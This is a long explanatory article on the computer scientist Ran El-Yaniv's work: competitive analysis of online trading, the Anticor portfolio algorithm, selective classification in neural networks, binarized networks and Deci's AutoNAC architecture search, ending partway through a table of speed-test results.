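# Ran El-Yaniv: from online algorithms in Toronto to the Technion, Deci and NVIDIA

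## Toronto: a doctorate on decisions made without knowing the future

Ran El-Yaniv is an Israeli computer scientist and a professor at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa. He received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1994, then held postdoctoral posts at MIT and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1998 he published a textbook on online algorithms with his doctoral supervisor, Allan Borodin. At the Technion he turned increasingly to machine learning, particularly selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer some inputs so that it is more accurate on the rest. The Technion gave him its Yanai Prize for teaching in 2016. He also co-founded Deci, a company that made neural networks cheaper to run, which NVIDIA bought in 2024. According to ACRC's announcement of a Technion talk, *On Entrepreneurship, Academia, and Deep Learning* (2025), by June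 2025 he was on leave from his professorship and led the Deci research team at NVIDIA as a Senior Director.

Most of that later work concerns classifiers and neural networks. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs.

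El-Yaniv's doctoral thesis is titled "On-Line Algorithms and Financial Decision Making", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Ran El-Yaniv* entry. An online algorithm must act on each piece of input as it arrives, without seeing what comes next (the word has nothing to do with the internet). Borodin and El-Yaniv (1998), in *Online Computation and Competitive Analysis*, give the example of a fitness club that charges 700 dollars for a year or 5 dollars a visit. A new member has to choose between them without knowing how long they will keep going.

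One sensible rule is to pay by the visit until the visits have cost 700 dollars, and to join at the next one. Somebody who quits before joining has paid what the best plan would have cost. Somebody who keeps going pays 1,400 dollars in all, while a person with foresight would have joined on the first day for 700. So the rule never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. That factor of two is its competitive ratio, the worst-case factor by which an online algorithm falls short of the best choice made with full knowledge of the future. A ratio of 1 would mean the algorithm always does as well as that choice. The guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds even for someone who has no idea how likely they are to quit.

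### Changing dollars into yen

El-Yaniv applied this measure to money while still a student. In *Competitive analysis of financial games* (1992), El-Yaniv, Amos Fiat, Richard Karp and G. Turpin consider a player who has to change a sum of dollars into yen over some period. Each day the player sees a new exchange rate and decides how many dollars to convert, but can't convert yen back. Technion's *Publications* list dates the journal version, by the same four authors, to 2001.

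Suppose the player knows only that the rate will stay between a floor $m$ and a ceiling $M$, and doesn't know how many days there will be. Any dollars left at the end are converted at the final rate, which is at least $m$. The simplest good rule is to convert everything on the first day the rate reaches $\sqrt{mM}$. This rule can fail in two ways. The rate may stop just short of the threshold and then fall to $m$, so the player gets $m$ instead of almost $\sqrt{mM}$. Or it may reach the threshold and then climb to $M$ after the player has converted everything. Either way, the loss is at most a factor of $\sqrt{M/m}$, and any other threshold makes one of the two failures worse. With $m=1$ and $M=4$, the threshold is 2 and the loss is at most a factor of 2.

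Selling in pieces does better, as a two-day game shows. The rate is again bounded by 1 and 4, and on the first day it is 2. A player who converts the whole dollar that day gets 2 yen, but could have had 4 if the rate rises to 4. A player who waits may get 1 yen when 2 were available. Each can lose by a factor of two. A player who converts half the dollar on each day gets 1.5 yen out of a possible 2 if the rate falls to 1, and 3 out of a possible 4 if it rises to 4. The loss is a factor of 4/3 in both cases.

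With many days the player can hedge like this continuously. The rule is to convert only when the rate hits a new high, and then only just enough to stay within a factor $r$ of the best possible result if the rate collapsed to $m$ and never recovered. Write $D(p)$ for the dollars left and $Y(p)$ for the yen in hand when the highest rate so far is $p$. The player then needs

$$Y(p) + m\,D(p) = \frac{p}{r}.$$

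Yen come only from converting dollars at the current rate, so $dY = -p\,dD$, and substituting this gives $dD/dp = -1/(r(p-m))$. Below $p = rm$ there is no reason to sell at all, since even the floor rate would keep the player within the factor. Starting with one dollar, the player can afford to run out only at $M$:

$$1=\int_{rm}^{M}\frac{dp}{r(p-m)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\ln\frac{M/m-1}{r-1}.$$

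For $M/m=4$ the solution is about 1.60, compared with 2 for the single sale. The player sells nothing until the rate passes 1.60, has sold about 31% of the dollars when it first reaches 2 and about 75% at 3, and parts with the last of them at 4. No rule that uses only the two bounds can guarantee more, because an opponent could raise the rate slowly and drop it to the floor as soon as the player had sold too little. (The two-day game has a lower ratio because the player knows how soon it ends.)

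The advantage of selling gradually grows with the uncertainty. If $M$ is a hundred times $m$, selling all at once has a ratio of 10 and selling gradually about 3.63. Both guarantees hold only while the rate stays between $m$ and $M$, and they weaken as a player widens those bounds to be safe.

### The textbook, and the complaint about worst cases

Trading takes up part of one chapter in the 1998 textbook. Neal Young, who reviewed it for Gasarch's *The Book Review Column* (1999), called it the first comprehensive guide to a field that had grown enormously since about 1985. Most of the fifteen chapters are about computing problems, such as ordering a list when people want some items more than others, moving a fixed number of servers to meet requests, and routing calls through a network. The trading chapter also contains a proof that randomness doesn't help in the yen problem, since selling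 in fractions already earns what a randomly chosen threshold would earn on average.

Young considered the book slightly more a reference work than a textbook, and mostly too advanced for undergraduates. But the University of Southern Denmark made it the set text for a course, and SDU's *Literature* page for that course links to two lists of errors in the book. Cambridge University Press sells a 2005 paperback of *Online Computation and Competitive Analysis*. Borodin has since worked on a newer text with Denis Pankratov, *Online and Other Myopic Algorithms*, and his page, *Allan Borodin*, has a June 2026 draft of the contents of its second volume.

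The standard objection to competitive analysis is that worst cases are too pessimistic to guide practice. The usual example is paging, which takes up three chapters of the book. A computer keeps $k$ pages of data in a small fast memory and, when it needs a page that isn't there (a miss), must choose one to throw out. No deterministic online rule for this has a competitive ratio below $k$. For a memory of 1,000 pages, the best guarantee is therefore at most 1,000 times as many misses as a method that knew the future would have. That is close to useless to an engineer and, as Young's review notes, far above what people see in practice. In two-way trading, where the player may buy back, the ratio is even worse, growing exponentially with the number of trading periods. *A risk–reward framework for the competitive analysis of financial games* (1999) argues that a method that only minimises the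 worst relative loss is "too inflexible" for many investors, who would accept more risk in return for some reward and may have a forecast.

Borodin and El-Yaniv answered in their introduction, which Young paraphrases. They argued that competitive analysis is interesting mathematics in its own right, that it was too soon to expect it to be worthwhile in every application, and that it was already useful in practice in some areas, such as routing in communication networks. This is a modest defence, and it concedes a lot about finance. One chapter of the book covers alternative models of paging that rule out unrealistic sequences of requests. In the last chapter, Borodin and El-Yaniv compare competitive analysis with other ways of deciding under uncertainty. They acknowledge that economists and statisticians had known a very similar approach decades earlier and had mostly dropped it for Bayesian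 methods, which start from probabilities.

El-Yaniv had examined the same question alone in a 1996 discussion paper, *Is It Rational to Be Competitive?* The paper characterises the competitive ratio by a set of axioms and compares it with other criteria for "strict uncertainty", where the decision-maker has no probabilities to work with. Strict uncertainty seems the right setting in which to defend the competitive ratio. A trader who knows only $m$ and $M$ can hardly do better than the gradual rule, but a trader with a decent forecast ignores useful information by following it.

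Researchers now try to design algorithms that use the forecast and still keep a guarantee. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) explains that these learning-augmented algorithms are judged on consistency, which is performance when the prediction is correct, and robustness, which is performance when an adversary picks the prediction. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) applies this approach to a later version of the yen problem, in which a buyer of energy also pays a charge for peak purchases, and proves that the two aims conflict. The proof uses two price sequences that are identical for an opening block of rounds and come with the same advice, to buy everything during that block. The advice is right for the first sequence, but in the second, prices drop immediately after the block. A buyer who trusts the advice enough to do well in the first sequence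 will have bought too much before prices drop in the second.

### Beating the best stock, on historical data

After moving to the Technion, El-Yaniv returned to research on investment with Borodin and Vincent Gogan of Toronto, this time putting measured returns ahead of worst-case guarantees. *Can We Learn to Beat the Best Stock* appeared in a conference version in 2003 and in full the following year (Borodin, El-Yaniv and Gogan, 2004).

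They started from a strategy called constant rebalancing, which means trading every day to restore a fixed mix of holdings. Suppose a market has only cash and one stock, which halves one day and doubles the next. Holding the stock earns nothing over each two-day cycle. An investor who returns to half cash and half stock each morning has 3/4 of the money after the bad day and multiplies that by 3/2 on the good day, so wealth grows by a factor of 9/8 every two days. Thomas Cover had already designed an algorithm whose wealth provably stays within a slowly growing factor of what the best fixed mix in hindsight would have earned. This guarantee helped little on real prices. Over 22 years of New York data, Cover's algorithm turned $1 into $26.99, while simply rebalancing to equal shares turned it into $27.07.

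The new algorithm, Anticor, pursues the same effect more aggressively. Each day, for every pair of stocks, it compares the latest $w$ trading days with the $w$ days before them. It moves money from stock A to stock B if A has grown faster than B in the latest window and A's movements in the earlier window correlate positively with B's in the latest one, which suggests that B follows A with a delay. It moves more money when that correlation is strong, and more still when either stock has tended to reverse its own earlier movements. It never forecasts a price. Because the results depend heavily on $w$, one version splits the money evenly over all windows from 2 to 30 days. A second version lets Anticor trade among its own variants as if they were stocks, then splits the money in the same way.

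The table gives the final value of one dollar, before commissions.

| Data | Equal holding of all stocks | Best single stock | Anticor | Anticor applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 36 stocks, 1962–1984 | 14.49 | 54.14 | 17,059,811 | 238,820,058 |
| Toronto, 88 stocks, 1994–1998 | 1.61 | 6.27 | 26.77 | 39.07 |
| S&P 500, 25 stocks, 1998–2003 | 1.34 | 3.77 | 5.56 | 5.88 |
| Dow Jones, 30 stocks, 2001–2003 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.28 |

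The New York figures look absurd, and El-Yaniv and his co-authors expected readers to distrust them. They point out that a gain of just under 0.3% a day, compounded over 5,651 days, comes to 17 million dollars. (They print 0.75% a day for the second version, which must be a mistake, because their own total works out at about 0.34%.) They also tested Anticor on each market's data in reverse order. It beat the best stock in every reversed market except Toronto, where it returned 7.12 against the best stock's 37.64.

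El-Yaniv and his colleagues developed the algorithm on the New York and Toronto prices and obtained the other two sets only after they had fixed it, so the last two rows are a fairer test of what an investor would have earned. Anticor's annual return was 110% and 93% on the first two sets, and 40% and 26% on the others. The lower returns are still well ahead of the market, but even those two sets were chosen with some hindsight. The 25 S&P companies were the largest as of April 2003, after the test period had ended. None of the four sets includes a bankruptcy, which matters a lot for a method that keeps shifting money into stocks that have lagged.

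Trading costs are the other big problem, since Anticor may trade every stock every day. With a commission factor of 0.1%, half charged on each purchase and half on each sale, the first version still beat the best stock in all four markets. It clearly beat the market only when the commission factor was below 0.4%. The simulation also assumes that every order goes through immediately at the closing price, that buying and selling prices are the same, and that the trades never move the market. Borodin and colleagues raise nearly all of these points, and add that the market would quickly react to any method that consistently beat it. They had no theory of why Anticor worked.

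### MIT and Jerusalem

They did hope to find one in an idea from El-Yaniv's postdoctoral years, which his publications place in the mid-1990s. In 1995 he published *The Statistical Adversary Allows Optimal Money-Making Trading Strategies* with Tom Leighton of MIT and three others. A statistical adversary may choose any sequence of prices whose statistics meet set constraints. This assumes something about the market, but less than a full probability model does, and it partly answers the complaint about pessimism.

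At the Hebrew University he had ties to its Center for Rationality and Interactive Decision Theory, which issued his paper on the rationality of the competitive ratio. A survey by El-Yaniv (1996), *Competitive Solutions For Online Financial Problems*, appeared in the university's discussion papers and covers search, replacement and portfolio selection. He then changed subject, and in 1997 he published a paper with Shai Fine and Naftali Tishby on classifying sequences of data, the earliest work on machine learning in the Technion list.

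## Technion: students and the problem of when a model should not answer

El-Yaniv moved gradually from online algorithms to machine learning. He was at the Technion by 2001, when his first two master's students there finished. Several of the early theses combined his old and new subjects. Rani Yaroshinski (2001) and Ziv Nevo (2002) both wrote on online learning, in which a program predicts each item before seeing the right answer, then learns from its mistakes. A Technion biography lists El-Yaniv on the editorial boards of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. According to Technion (2016), he was still an associate professor when he won the Yanai Prize, as one of eleven winners who each received 100,000 shekels.

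His Technion page lists five doctoral and 31 master's graduates, the latest from 2022. Dmitry Pechyony's doctorate (2009) was on transductive learning, where the unlabelled examples to be classified are available in advance. Guy Uziel (2020) applied machine learning to choosing investment portfolios. Two master's students wrote about neural networks for jazz improvisation, and another, Itay Hubara, wrote about compressing networks into binary values. The most common theme is selective prediction, with "selective" in the titles of five theses.

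### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how well selective prediction works. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Suppose a model receives 1,000 images, answers 600 and gets 12 of them wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 12/600, or 2%. The 400 images it declined lower its coverage but don't count as errors.

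In symbols, a selective classifier is a pair: a classifier $f$, and a function $g$ that is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{coverage}=E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. It is useful because some mistakes are serious and a person can often take over. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as "the ability to know what you don't know, which can make you smarter". Their examples include a car that hands control back to its driver and a medical system that passes difficult cases to experts. An older approach assigns a penalty to each error and each refusal and minimises the total, but they doubt that anybody could set sensible penalties for switching off an autopilot.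 They let the user choose an error rate instead.

### Answering without error

Yair Wiener, who finished his doctorate in 2013, studied what a model that can decline to answer could achieve in principle. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener ask whether a learner can avoid all errors and still answer a useful share of inputs. They assume that the data contain no noise and that one of the rules the learner is considering is exactly right.

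A model can avoid wrong answers by abstaining wherever the rules that fit its training data give different answers. Suppose it must tell sick patients from healthy ones by temperature, and the true rule is an unknown cut-off. If the warmest healthy patient in the training data had 37.4 °C and the coolest sick one 38.1 °C, every cut-off in between fits. All of these cut-offs classify a new patient at 37.0 °C as healthy and one at 39.0 °C as sick, and because the true cut-off is among them, both answers must be correct. A patient at 37.8 °C would be healthy under some of the cut-offs and sick under others, so the model abstains. With 100 training patients, the gap will contain about 2% of new patients on average, and with 1,000, about 0.2%.

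El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other error-free method can answer more. With $N$ candidate rules and $m$ training examples, the share of inputs that the learner declines is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$\frac{N+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

An error-free learner may need vastly more data than one that answers everything and tolerates some errors. The second learner's error bound grows only with $\ln N$, which for a thousand rules is about 7 instead of 1,000. They also construct a case where no error-free learner can do much better, so better analysis couldn't improve the error-free bound much.

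With infinitely many candidate rules, there may be no useful guarantee. For example, a learner might use a straight line to separate categories when all the points lie on a circle and belong to the same category. However many points it has seen, some line separates a new point from all of them. Some rules that fit the training data therefore put the new point in one category and some put it in the other, so the learner has to abstain on every new point. Real data are rarely this difficult, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a coverage guarantee for data that form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They also give a fast test for straight-line rules. The learner adds the new point to the training data with one label, then with the other, and abstains if a line can separate the categories both times.

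The argument fails when the data are noisy, because the best rule may then get some training examples wrong. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) aim only to match the best rule in the set on the inputs that the learner answers. The exact method is too hard to compute, so they approximate it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the best rule may also be a poor one.

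### Setting a threshold on a neural network

Yonatan Geifman, who finished his doctorate in 2019 and later became Deci's chief executive, took a more practical approach. In the 2017 paper, he and El-Yaniv start with a fully trained network and decide only which of its answers to keep. The network's last layer gives every category a positive score, and the scores add up to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the highest score as the network's confidence and call it softmax response. The method can work even if this score is a bad estimate of the probability of being right, as long as it ranks images roughly by how likely the network is to classify them correctly.

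The user picks a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take $m$ labelled images that the network didn't train on and sort them by confidence.
2. Put the threshold at the middle image and count the mistakes among the images above it.
3. Find the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few mistakes. For $e$ mistakes on $n$ answered images, this is the $b$ that solves

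$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of thresholds that the procedure will try.

4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more images. Otherwise raise it. Keep halving the range in this way, which takes about 15 steps for 25,000 images.

Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ makes all the bounds hold at the same time. The guaranteed limit on the error rate is always higher than the observed rate, and much higher for small samples. For the model that got 12 of 600 answers wrong, the observed error is 2%, but with $\delta$ set to 0.001 the procedure would guarantee only that the error is at most about 5%.

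The main test was on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard network called ResNet-50. When an answer counted as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses, the network answered 59% of the test images with a 2% error target and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only its top guess counted, which is harder, it answered only 26% of the images with a 2% target and 65% with a 10% target.

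Geifman and El-Yaniv give these guarantees as 99.9% certain, which looks too high. When they set the threshold for the 2% target with five guesses, the network made about 269 mistakes on about 14,850 accepted images. A network with a true error rate of 2% would make that few mistakes about one time in twenty, but 99.9% certainty requires no more than one in a thousand. Their own formula gives a bound of about 2.3% at that level of certainty. Still, the test error stayed below the stated bound in every experiment they report.

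### Training a network to abstain

The network in the 2017 paper had learned to classify every image, including those it would later decline to classify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that this wastes effort. They imagine an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, from which students choose five to answer. Alice, who studies only the five easiest topics, will probably get a better grade than Bob, who studies all ten.

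SelectiveNet therefore learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. The user chooses a target coverage $c$, and the network has three outputs. The first predicts the category. The second is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the network answers. The third also predicts the category, but for every image and only during training. The training procedure minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big[\text{selective risk}+32\,\max(0,\,c-\text{coverage})^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\big[\text{error of the third output}\big].$$

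The squared term penalises the network for answering too few images. Without the third output, the network would settle on a subset of images, often the wrong one, before it had learned what images look like. Coverage on new images can still miss the target (a network trained for 75% answered 80%), so Geifman and El-Yaniv then adjust the cut-off using unlabelled images.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

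| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 |

At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet made nearly a quarter fewer mistakes, or about 7 fewer in 7,000 answers. The gain was larger on photographs of cats and dogs, where it roughly halved the error at 80% coverage, from 0.68% to 0.35%. It made no difference on house numbers at 95% coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, credits SelectiveNet as the first deliberate attempt to build abstention into a network's design.

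### Comparing 523 classifiers

Ido Galil looked at networks that other people had already trained. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, took 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections and measured how well each one's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. (Mohammed Dabbah had finished his master's with El-Yaniv the year before and was by then at Amazon.)

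This is different from a model's accuracy, and they illustrate the difference with two stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts on B's advice only when its confidence is 0.6 never makes a mistake, while 5% of A's tips are wrong and the investor can't tell which. Several popular measures of uncertainty don't show B's advantage. One that does is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

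On real networks, design mattered a lot. Some vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, did best. One reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% on the most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network of another design, never reached 95% at any coverage, although it was more accurate overall than a smaller transformer that stayed above 95% at every coverage below one half. For a job that allows abstention, the smaller transformer would have been the better choice.

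The most helpful training method was knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The finding is fairly convincing because Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in the method under test. Distillation helped even when the copied model's own confidence estimates were much worse. The researchers don't have a full explanation for this.

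Galil then worked with Shani Goren, a master's student, on a less drastic way to abstain. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a model assigns a confidence of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. An ordinary selective classifier with a threshold above 0.33 would return no answer, but a hierarchical one would return "malignant", because the model's combined confidence in the three types is 99%.

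The method needs a tree of categories, such as Labrador, dog, mammal, animal. It starts from the most likely specific category and climbs towards the root. At each step it adds up the scores of all the specific categories below, and it stops when the total reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can make a right answer vaguer but never turns it into a wrong one. Since "animal" would be a safe answer for any photograph of an animal, coverage here has to measure how specific an answer is:

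$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\ln(\text{specific categories below the answer})}{\ln(\text{all specific categories})}.$$

On ImageNet, a group of ten categories out of 1,000 has a coverage of two thirds, and the root, which includes all 1,000, has zero coverage. One transformer's error fell from 13% when it always gave a specific category to 4% at 80% coverage. But the benefit depends on the tree. If a model can't distinguish a benign tumour from a malignant one, it moves up to "tumour", which the doctor already knew.

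Galil gave both the Technion and NVIDIA as his affiliations in that paper. His supervisor's Technion page still lists him as a doctoral candidate, but the page also still lists El-Yaniv as chief scientist of Deci, so Galil may have finished his doctorate since it was updated.

### Plain thresholds and changing data

Later comparisons raise doubts about whether SelectiveNet is worth the extra training. In one set of results in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), its error at 90% coverage is 7.1%, against 6.4% for softmax response. The margins of error are about half a point each, so softmax response may not be better, but these results show no advantage for SelectiveNet. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports, in agreement with earlier work, that SelectiveNet does better when softmax response decides which images to decline than when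 the output trained for that purpose does. SelectiveNet's training may still produce a better classifier, but that output, its most distinctive part, seems weak. A plain threshold on an ordinary network is a sensible first choice, and it takes much less computation because changing the coverage doesn't require retraining.

All these methods fall well short of the ideal. A model that is right on 80% of inputs could in principle answer 80% of them without error, if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to several causes, including ambiguous inputs, weak models, poor ranking and small samples. They argue that rescaling a model's confidence to match its real accuracy helps little, because it rarely changes the ranking.

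Galil and colleagues had found, by contrast, that one kind of rescaling, temperature scaling, usually improved the ranking. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant before they are turned into probabilities. This can't change which of two images has the higher confidence when there are only two categories, but it can when there are 1,000, because the top probability then also depends on how the other 999 scores are spread. That may account for some of the disagreement.

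More seriously, the 2017 guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. If a hospital sets the threshold with one scanner and then buys another, the guarantee no longer applies, and the network may be confidently wrong about the new scans. Rabanser and Papernot treat such shifts as a separate source of error that needs its own training methods.

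El-Yaniv's group has worked on detecting when this happens. ML Anthology's *El-Yaniv, Ran* lists *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* (2014), with Maayan Harel, Shie Mannor and Koby Crammer, and *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), with Guy Bar-Shalom and Geifman. A companion to the study of 523 classifiers tested the same networks on images from categories missing from their training, and vision transformers and networks trained with distillation again did well. Such detection can warn an operator that a guarantee has lapsed, but somebody still has to label new images and set a new threshold to restore it.

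Researchers are now extending selective prediction to models that write text. A photo caption is harder to judge than a category because there is no fixed list of captions to score, and many different captions may be right. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) add a separate model that converts images and sentences into points in the same space. In the simplest version, the system withholds a caption that lands too far from its image. These distances are unreliable, so they also look up similar images in a reference collection. They average the points for those images' captions, compare the new caption with that average, and check whether it fits better than deliberately wrong alternatives. This did better than the simplest version on captioning, matching images to text and fine-grained classification. It needs no retraining, so it also works with commercial models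 whose internals are secret.

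## Deci: a company built on faster neural networks

Several years before he co-founded Deci, El-Yaniv worked on neural networks that need less computation with Itay Hubara, one of his master's students. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output, called an activation. Computers commonly use 32 bits for each of these numbers. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) used a single bit, so that every weight and activation was either +1 or −1. Hubara and Matthieu Courbariaux, of the Université de Montréal, contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Daniel Soudry, El-Yaniv and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

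Multiplying two such numbers gives +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. A unit with $n$ inputs, $k$ of which match their weights, therefore computes

$$k-(n-k)=2k-n.$$

If four of five inputs match, the total is 3. The chip only has to compare bits and count the matches, and it can compare 32 pairs at once. The network also needs only 1/32 of the memory, which may matter even more. Courbariaux and his co-authors cite figures of at least 1,300 picojoules of energy for fetching 64 bits from a computer's main memory and about 4 for multiplying two 32-bit numbers. They expected binary networks to use less than 1/32 of the energy, but didn't measure it.

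Binary networks are awkward to train because training normally changes each weight by tiny amounts, and a binary weight can only flip. They kept a precise copy of every weight, between −1 and +1, and used only its sign in the network's calculations. If the copy is 0.02 and training lowers it by 0.03, the binary weight flips from +1 to −1. Training also depends on estimating how a small change in each number would affect the error. A small change almost never alters a sign, so the correct estimate is nearly always zero and the network would learn nothing. To avoid this, they calculated the estimates as if the sign changed smoothly between −1 and +1. Because training still needs the precise copies, most of the savings come at inference.

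On handwritten digits, their best binary network got 0.96% wrong, about the same as the best ordinary network in their comparison (0.94%). The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where the error rates were 10.15% and 7.62%. The digit network ran seven times faster on an NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU) with their code than with an unoptimised program. For multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a network does, their code was 23 times faster than that program and 3.4 times faster than NVIDIA's optimised library, which is the fairer comparison.

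The method lost accuracy on harder images. In *Quantized Neural Networks*, Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) tried it on ImageNet with AlexNet, an older network whose first guess was right 56.6% of the time. With one bit for each weight and activation, this fell to 41.8%. Allowing two bits for each activation raised it to 51.0% but doubled the arithmetic. GoogleNet, which has fewer weights, dropped from 71.6% to 47.1% with one bit and recovered to 66.5% with four. Using fewer bits per number is called quantization. These results suggest that one bit is too few for a difficult task.

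### Searching for a better design

Another way to reduce the computation a network needs is to change how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Neural architecture search automates this by looking for a design that meets set targets for accuracy, speed or memory. Someone must first define which designs the search may consider, how it chooses the next one to try and how it judges them. Judging takes the most computation, because training every candidate from scratch can take thousands of days of GPU time. Most methods therefore train candidates only briefly or let them share weights.

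In *Deep Active Learning with a Neural Architecture Search*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2018) applied such a search to active learning, in which a model picks the unlabelled images it would probably learn most from and people label them. Researchers had usually fixed the network's design in advance, but Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that a large network will fit a small set of labels too closely and then choose badly which images to label next.

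Instead, they let the network grow as they added labels. On the first 2,000 labels, their search settled on a small network of two stacks with one block of layers each. After another batch of labels, it could keep that design or move to two stacks of two blocks or three stacks of one. It trained all three for a quarter of the usual time, kept the one that made the fewest errors on images set aside for testing, and trained it fully. Each round therefore took only 1.75 times the computation of training a single network.

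On CIFAR-10, a small fixed network did better than ResNet-18, a larger standard network, with fewer than roughly 15,000 labels, and worse with more. The growing network beat both over almost the whole range, up to 50,000 labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed to improve accuracy, not speed, and nothing they published ties the method to the product they later sold. El-Yaniv's white papers for Deci don't cite the method, though they cite the binary networks as an example of quantization, which customers could combine with Deci's own technique.

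### The founders

Geifman, El-Yaniv and Jonathan Elial founded Deci in 2019 and based it in Tel Aviv. Geifman was chief executive, El-Yaniv chief scientist and Elial chief operating officer. The name comes from the Latin for "tenth".

Geifman explained the idea in an interview with Farber-Ball (2021), in *Optimizing AI with AI*. During his doctorate, he had needed many rounds of trial and error to find a good model, and each round took a lot of computing. At Google, he then saw models that had to work on a huge scale, and concluded that developers should consider speed and memory while designing a model. By late 2021, Deci had 35 employees and several large American customers. Some chip companies, which he didn't name, had asked for help designing their next generation of chips.

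In *Israeli startup Deci.ai accelerates Nvidia's growth* (2025), Globes described some of the founders as former Google executives, which looks like an exaggeration. Geifman interned at Google AI Research during his doctorate, according to ICON's *Deci* profile. AI Accelerator Institute says he was on the team for MorphNet, a Google method for resizing a network's layers to fit a computing budget. El-Yaniv had been a visiting staff research scientist at Google. Farber-Ball mentions no Google job for Elial, who had served with Geifman in an air force intelligence unit.

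### How AutoNAC worked

El-Yaniv described the company's main technology in Deci's *Introduction to Automated Neural Architecture Construction Technology*, a white paper aimed at customers. AutoNAC, as Deci called it, needed a trained network, the customer's data and access to the chip on which the network would run. It then looked for the fastest design that was at least as accurate as the original:

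$$a^*=\arg\min_{a\in A}\ \mathrm{Lat}_H(a,D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Acc}(a,D)\ge\mathrm{Acc}(a_0,D).$$

Here $a_0$ is the customer's network and $A$ is the set of candidate designs. $\mathrm{Lat}_H(a,D)$ is the latency, the average time that design $a$ takes to process one input from the data $D$ on chip $H$, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy. A customer could also set other goals, such as a limit on memory.

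AutoNAC built the set $A$ from operations that the chip supported. It started from the customer's network, reused several of its trained layers, and used prediction models to decide which changes to try. It also timed some candidates on the chip. Many researchers had instead estimated a network's speed by counting its arithmetic operations, which can be inaccurate.

In a second white paper, from 2021, Deci gives an example of why timing matters. On NVIDIA's T4 chip, ResNet-50 took 6.79 milliseconds per image and a newer network, EfficientNet-B0, took 11.18. El-Yaniv's team then ran both through a compiler, software that merges a network's steps to suit a particular chip. EfficientNet-B0 became about five times faster and ended up twice as fast as ResNet-50, so a search that ignored the compiler would have picked the wrong network.

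A later version of AutoNAC took as input performance targets and a description of the data, such as image resolution and the number of categories. According to Deci, it included a predictor that used a network's layout to estimate how accurate the network could become.

The search algorithm was proprietary. Customers could time the finished network and test its accuracy on their own data, but outsiders couldn't tell how often AutoNAC failed or whether a simpler search would have found an equally good network. El-Yaniv wrote that AutoNAC would find a suitable design "with a high probability" if the search space contained one, but he gave no figure or proof. He also said that finding each of Deci's own image networks took roughly four times the computation of training one network. Nobody without the algorithm could check that number, which would be remarkably low.

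### Speed tests

The company's best-known result came from MLPerf, a set of industry tests for machine learning speed. In 2020 Deci worked with Intel to speed up ResNet-50 on ordinary processors. The table gives the latency in milliseconds.

| Processor | ResNet-50, 32-bit | ResNet-50, 8-bit | AutoNAC's network, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro laptop, 2019 | 83 | 83 | 7 |
| Intel Cascade Lake server chip, 1 core | 76 | 21 | 6.45 |
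| Intel Cascade Lake server chip, 8 cores | 11 | 5.5 | 2.13 |

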